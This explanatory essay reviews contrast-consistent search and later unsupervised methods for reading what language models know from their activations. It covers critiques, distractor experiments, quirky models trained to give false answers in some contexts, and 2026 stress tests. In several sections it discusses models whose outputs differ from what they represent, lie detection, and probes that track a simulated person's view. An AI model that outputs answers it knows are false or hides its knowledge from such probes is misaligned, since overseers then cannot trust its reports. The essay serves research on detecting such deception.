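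*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) showed that the confidence loss also steers the probe away from directions in which the activations barely vary and towards ones in which they vary a lot, an effect the loss's inventors hadn't described. Along a direction with little variation, every probability stays close to 0.5, so the probabilities are automatically consistent.

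Gradient descent adjusts θ and b to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss. Training a probe is fast because the language model doesn't change.

### Which answer means "true"

The first two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite predictions. A probe that gives high probabilities to false statements can fit just as well as one that gives equally high probabilities to true ones. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without establishing which group is true.

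Burns and colleagues settled this by scoring both labellings on the test set and reporting the better one. If a probe's predictions were right 30% of the time, they swapped all of them and reported 70%.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in a review of the paper. The choice uses a piece of information from the correct answers, which weakens the claim that CCS uses no labels. It also gives CCS an advantage because its score, unlike those of the competing methods, can never fall below 50%. Chan complained that the main text covered this in one sentence. He thought a fairer comparison would lower the headline numbers significantly but leave the results broadly intact, though he relied on other people's experiments for this.

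The size of the advantage depends on the probe. If a probe answered 400 test questions by coin flips, picking the better labelling would raise its expected score from 50% to only about 52%. But a random direction in a real model may separate true statements from false ones fairly well by luck, and the rule then always picks the labelling that gets most of them right. Roger found that untrained probes with random weights scored well above 50%, so 50% is too low a baseline for judging CCS.

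In an appendix, Burns and colleagues sketched a way to identify the true group without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" is false, and the probe must have put it in the false group. Joining the two with "or" instead makes a true statement, which identifies the true group. This method works only if the model can evaluate such combinations, and the published scores don't use it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later applied logic of this kind in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

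### Accuracy in 2022

The study covered six language models and ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, questions about a passage, everyday physics and the endings of short stories. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and held back 40% for testing. They worded the questions in about nine ways per dataset, since language models can be sensitive to phrasing.

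The researchers compared CCS with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers questions correctly without examples or further training. They calibrated the zero-shot answers to correct for any general preference for one answer over the other. For an upper limit, they trained an ordinary probe on the same activations with the correct labels.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
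|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets, so its high zero-shot score is weak evidence of how well prompting works on unfamiliar tasks. Including T0 would shrink CCS's lead over zero-shot to about one point, roughly 72% to 71%.

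The four-point gain is also uneven across models. CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa, and T5 alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement. The average gain on the four models other than T5 is a little under two points. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from sampling test questions at no more than 0.8 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain a four-point gap, though a different choice of models could have changed it.

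It is arguably more surprising that CCS, which uses no labels, came close to prompting at all. But the probe trained with labels beat CCS by 12.5 points, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS didn't extract.

CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording than zero-shot answering. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot. It also needed little data, and sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results then varied a lot between datasets. Two simpler clustering methods applied to the same contrast pairs came within about a point of CCS's average accuracy.

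Burns and colleagues then tested whether a probe had learned something peculiar to its dataset, such as which label was more often correct. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, including ones with completely different labels. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on this transfer test, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers suggested that reviews make good training data because a model can easily distinguish right answers from wrong ones in them.

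"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" concluded that models may have a representation related to truth that is common to many tasks. The transfer scores support this, but less strongly because the better labelling was chosen for each test set. A probe that picked out true statements in one dataset and false statements in another would still have scored well on both.

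### Misleading prompts

A method for finding out what a model knows should keep working when the model's answers are wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before each real question. In one, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and in another, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955. They hoped the models would imitate these and answer the real question wrongly.

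Most of the models were hardly affected, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose by three points. The exception was UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions. Its zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its accuracy with CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

That result depends on using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, rather than its decoder, which produces the answer. With decoder activations, the misleading text lowered the CCS score from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as the zero-shot one. Apparently the text mostly affected the later part of the network, and CCS avoided the effect by using activations from the earlier part.

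It is less clear that the prefix made UnifiedQA give answers it knew to be false. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues reported that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The prefix may have made the input so unlike the model's training data that the model performed worse for reasons unrelated to truth. On film reviews, the prefix pushed the model's most likely outputs away from "positive" and "negative" and towards irrelevant words and numbers, but this would also happen if the unfamiliar input had only disrupted the model's performance. The experiment shows that CCS can remain accurate when the quality of a model's output drops, but not that it can detect when a model outputs something it knows is false.

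A smaller experiment with DeBERTa supports the same limited conclusion. DeBERTa was trained to fill in blanks, so when a text has no blanks, its output is mostly a copy of the input. Burns and colleagues used a version that had not been further trained for prompting, and gave it Amazon reviews with the label in the middle of the prompt instead of at the end. Zero-shot prompting adapted to this setting scored 71.6%, and CCS scored 93.7%. The activations evidently contained information that the output reflected poorly.

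### What the researchers left untested

CCS can succeed only if some direction in the model's activations separates true statements from false ones. This requires that the model can work out whether a statement is true and does so while processing it. Burns and colleagues didn't know when these conditions hold. A model might be able to judge a claim but never do so, because judging it doesn't help predict the next word.

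They also said the method handled only questions with two clear-cut answers, needed better-calibrated probabilities, and was sometimes unreliable. Burns noted that it still occasionally did no better than chance and seemed less consistent on models like GPT-J, which generate text one token at a time.

None of the experiments involved deliberate lying. Burns and colleagues knew of no existing setup for testing lie detection, but proposed it as a good trial for CCS once somebody built one. They had in mind agents trained to play games such as Diplomacy, in which players gain by deceiving each other. Such an agent's statements might differ from what its activations represented, though the researchers thought CCS might need changes to detect the difference.

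These datasets also couldn't separate what a model believes from what a person would say. People already knew the answers to all the questions, so the direct translator and the human simulator from ARC's report would have earned the same score. Burns acknowledged that the paper didn't address this. He guessed that the language models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", and that more capable models might also represent their own view. He hoped researchers could then list the few features that behaved like truth and use further consistency checks to identify the one that represented the model's own view.

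## Does contrast-consistent search find what a model knows?

Many alignment researchers were enthusiastic about contrast-consistent search (CCS). According to Lawrence Chan's review, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, called it "Very Dignified Work!" An editor of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, knew dozens of people who wanted to start similar research.

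Burns was more careful in a post accompanying the paper. He wrote that the results did not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS could recover knowledge that people lack. He thought future models would probably represent truth in a simple way on questions nobody can answer, but said the results did not show this either.

He also explained why he hoped researchers could list a model's "truth-like" features and pick out the model's own view. Working out whether Bill Gates would agree with each statement it reads wouldn't help a model unless the prompt asked about him, so the model should have only a few such features. Researchers could find one, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had them all. To identify the model's own view, they could use questions that only the model can answer. The feature for human opinion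 should stay near 50% on these, while the feature for the model's own view should give confident answers.

Robert Huben doubted in December 2022 that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds what a model knows. Language models are good at role-play, so he thought there might be hundreds of truth-like features, one for each viewpoint, which disagree in complicated ways. He also objected that Burns and his coauthors had scored CCS against the correct answers, which measures a model's knowledge only if the model knows those answers. A probe could do well on the test questions but badly on "are you planning to kill us all?"

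A reply under Burns's post, evidently by Christiano, argued that the main issue was how simply a model represents truth. If truth lies along a single direction, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in ARC's report, and training with labels and a regularizer should find it too. Christiano thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level. He wasn't surprised that CCS could compete with prompting, because a feature close to what the model is about to output should be easy to find, so he cared more about how far CCS beat prompting. He estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between prompting and a probe trained with labels, but the published averages give about a quarter, or 40% if the prompted answers are left uncalibrated.

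### What the consistency loss contributes

Scott Emmons argued in May 2023 that almost all of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs, not the new loss. He cited results from the original paper, in which Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that subtracted one list of activations in each pair from the other. One used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, then sorted the questions by which side of zero they fell on. It scored 70.1%. The other looked for a direction along which the differences form two clumps, and scored 70.2%. CCS scored 71.2%, and both simpler methods beat it on RoBERTa.

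Neither method has a consistency loss, but PCA rewards something similar. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the positions of the two texts along some direction. Both average zero after the usual subtraction, so

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻].

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the positions have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. This observation, which Emmons credited to Nora Belrose, suggests that CCS's particular loss is unnecessary, though the opposition between the two texts may still matter. Schouten and Bloem later got similar accuracy by calculating the directions algebraically.

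Roger's experiments in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* suggest the same thing. He found that CCS probes were often inconsistent on questions outside their training data, and their loss was sometimes worse than the 0.2 that a probe would get by always outputting 0.4. The probes could still be accurate. For example, a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.95 and the "No" text 0.9 rates both as likely to be true and has a loss of about 1.5. But its averaged prediction is 0.525, so its answer is "Yes", which may well be right.

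Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained 20 probes in sequence, each unable to use the directions of the earlier ones. Accuracy barely fell; on UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there were many truth-like features and that identifying the model's beliefs would take much more information than Burns hoped.

One of the CCS researchers, evidently Burns, replied that the 20 probes might all be making the same distinction. Suppose every true statement has activations (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, ..., −1). Each activation gives a different direction that separates them perfectly, but all these directions sort the statements the same way. The reply seems right to me geometrically, but it doesn't show that the real probes agree. Checking that would require comparing their answers question by question.

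### Zero loss without knowledge

Even a perfectly consistent probe need not track truth. Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

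confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.

The averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so the probe answers every question with h. For example, h could be 1 whenever the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so the probe answers "Yes", but it would answer "Yes" with equal confidence to any question with an even number of letters whose correct answer is "No".

A second theorem applies to any probe. Replacing each of its two probabilities, p, with 1 − p on any chosen questions flips the answers to those questions but doesn't change the corrected, symmetrical version of the loss.

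These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, not that CCS finds them. A real CCS probe only adds up weighted activations, and there may be no direction in the activations that corresponds to the number of letters. Gradient descent may also favour some directions over others. The theorems undercut the argument that a low loss is itself a sign of knowledge, but experiments are needed to establish what CCS finds in practice.

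Levinstein and Herrmann had already reported in 2023 that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone could not guarantee that a probe would find truth. Chan thought some of their results might mean that the probes were detecting which answer word a text contained, because subtracting the averages had not fully removed that information.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

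Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the questions to see whether CCS would detect them. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment, the model read film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", as in the original study. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA, another clustering method and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and some of the probes did so perfectly.

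This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same added word, and a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. One of the researchers explained in an online discussion that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the label:

| Label in the text | Ends in "Banana" | Ends in "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | +1 | −1 |
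| "negative" | −1 | +1 |

Each row averages zero, so subtracting the average for each label doesn't change the combination. A probe that detects this combination rates the "positive" text true and the "negative" text false for every Banana review, and does the reverse for every Shed review. Its answers are confident and consistent, but depend only on the added word. Huben had warned of something similar in 2022, but Burns told him that the method didn't seem to find such features in practice.

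This combination is hard to remove without also removing truth, because the probe that CCS is supposed to find combines the label with the sentiment of the review in the same way.

Real data rarely contain randomly inserted words like "banana", so the second experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

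Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that these probes may detect only whether the label matches the word in the sentence about Alice, without representing her beliefs at all.

That explanation doesn't fit the third experiment so easily, because Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, when she gave a wrong answer on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. The clustering methods mostly stayed accurate, so this result is less general than the first two. But it is closer to what ARC feared, because the probe's answers match what someone in the text would say.

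The fourth experiment changed only the wording of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal answers free of popular myths, whether or not it attributed those answers to a fictional professor. Farquhar and colleagues argued that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because the instructions may change whether the model evaluates a claim at all, and Burns and colleagues had said that CCS requires it to do so. The differences were also less systematic in other models.

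In all these experiments, probes trained with correct labels worked well, so the activations still contained information about the right answers. The unsupervised methods picked out a more prominent feature instead.

### Few truth-like features or many

Farquhar and colleagues also disputed Burns's hope of listing every truth-like feature. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. More consistency checks would rule out the "Banana" and "Shed" features but perhaps not the beliefs of a well-simulated person.

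Burns had acknowledged that a prompt could bring up another person's view, and the prompts in the Alice experiments did. Those experiments therefore don't show that a model represents hundreds of viewpoints on an ordinary question. But a user can't always tell which viewpoints a text brings up. Burns's test with very hard questions would also fail if the model simulated another highly capable AI, which might be as confident as the model itself.

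In a poll among themselves, five of the six researchers saw a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help align AI systems. They put the chance at 70% for consistency-based methods without labels in general.

### Models trained to give false answers

The disagreement arose partly because nobody had a good test in which a model's answers differed from its knowledge. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to give false answers in some contexts and true ones in others. They trained probes on the truthful contexts and tested them on the untruthful ones.

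Probes on the middle layers generalized well, with or without labels, and carried over from easy questions to hard ones. The models evidently still represented the right answer when their training made them output something else. Standard anomaly detection methods could also flag, without labelled examples, when a model had stopped tracking the truth.

This is better evidence for Burns's idea than the misleading prompts of 2022, because the researchers knew that the models' false answers came from training rather than confusion. However, the models had learned to give false answers only in contexts the researchers chose, and nothing in their training rewarded hiding what they represented.

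### Labels that predict one another

Burns later worked on a method that drops probes altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a dataset and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for the set of labels, D, with the highest score:

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

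Here yᵢ is the label on example xᵢ, and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can use to predict them. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled correct, and α sets the balance between the sum and this count. Without I(D), giving every example the same label would score well.

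There are too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and resolves any contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e<sup>−d/T</sup>, where T shrinks as the search goes on. A fall of 1 survives 37% of the time when T is 1, but only about 2% of the time when T is 0.25.

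Training on these labels matched training on the correct ones on TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school maths problems. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. The most relevant result for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) came from guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that people do badly. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, as high as training on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did about as well as one trained with human labels, but it was worse on maths and coding.

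ICM relies on the model's own predictions, which Burns avoided in 2022 because they mostly reflect what people would write. A set of labels based on a popular misconception could also be easy to predict and free of contradictions. The TruthfulQA result suggests this doesn't always happen, at least where the model can recognize the misconceptions.

ICM also fails when nothing in the prompt points the model to the right concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Their summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that ICM can't handle long inputs, because the model has to read many examples at once.

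*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. In this theory, the most coherent set of behaviours is the one with the shortest description, as measured by the pretrained model. Coherence therefore acts as a regularizer, and its success depends on the truth being simpler than the alternatives under that measure, much as Christiano had argued about CCS.

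### Harder tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on datasets designed to resemble real uses more closely. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

They first added distractions to maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They then asked whether each of a set of political claims was factually correct, but almost every method sorted the claims more by political leaning than by correctness. These claims contained no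 inserted distractions, so the result answers the complaint that Farquhar and colleagues' examples were artificial.

The next problem was unbalanced training data. Burns and colleagues had trained on equal numbers of each answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had already shown that CCS can fail when the numbers are unequal. Someone looking for malicious code, for example, will have mostly harmless code to train on. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that trained on them exceeded 75%. A probe trained on labeled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% on the larger model but only 67% on the smaller one.

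On maths problems, CCS got significantly worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, but did at least as well as usual when every one was incorrect. The researchers found the second result surprising because subtracting the averages should have removed much of the information about truth in both cases.

Finally, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but the methods tended to be about equally confident on both. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that one prompting method classified every liberal answer as correct.

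Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped but never reliably. Canavan and colleagues warned that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they had no correct answers to check against. They did not test methods that retrain the model, so the results don't directly cover ICM, but they did test a prompting method that produces similarly accurate labels with less compute. They also left open whether stricter consistency checks than those in CCS would work better.
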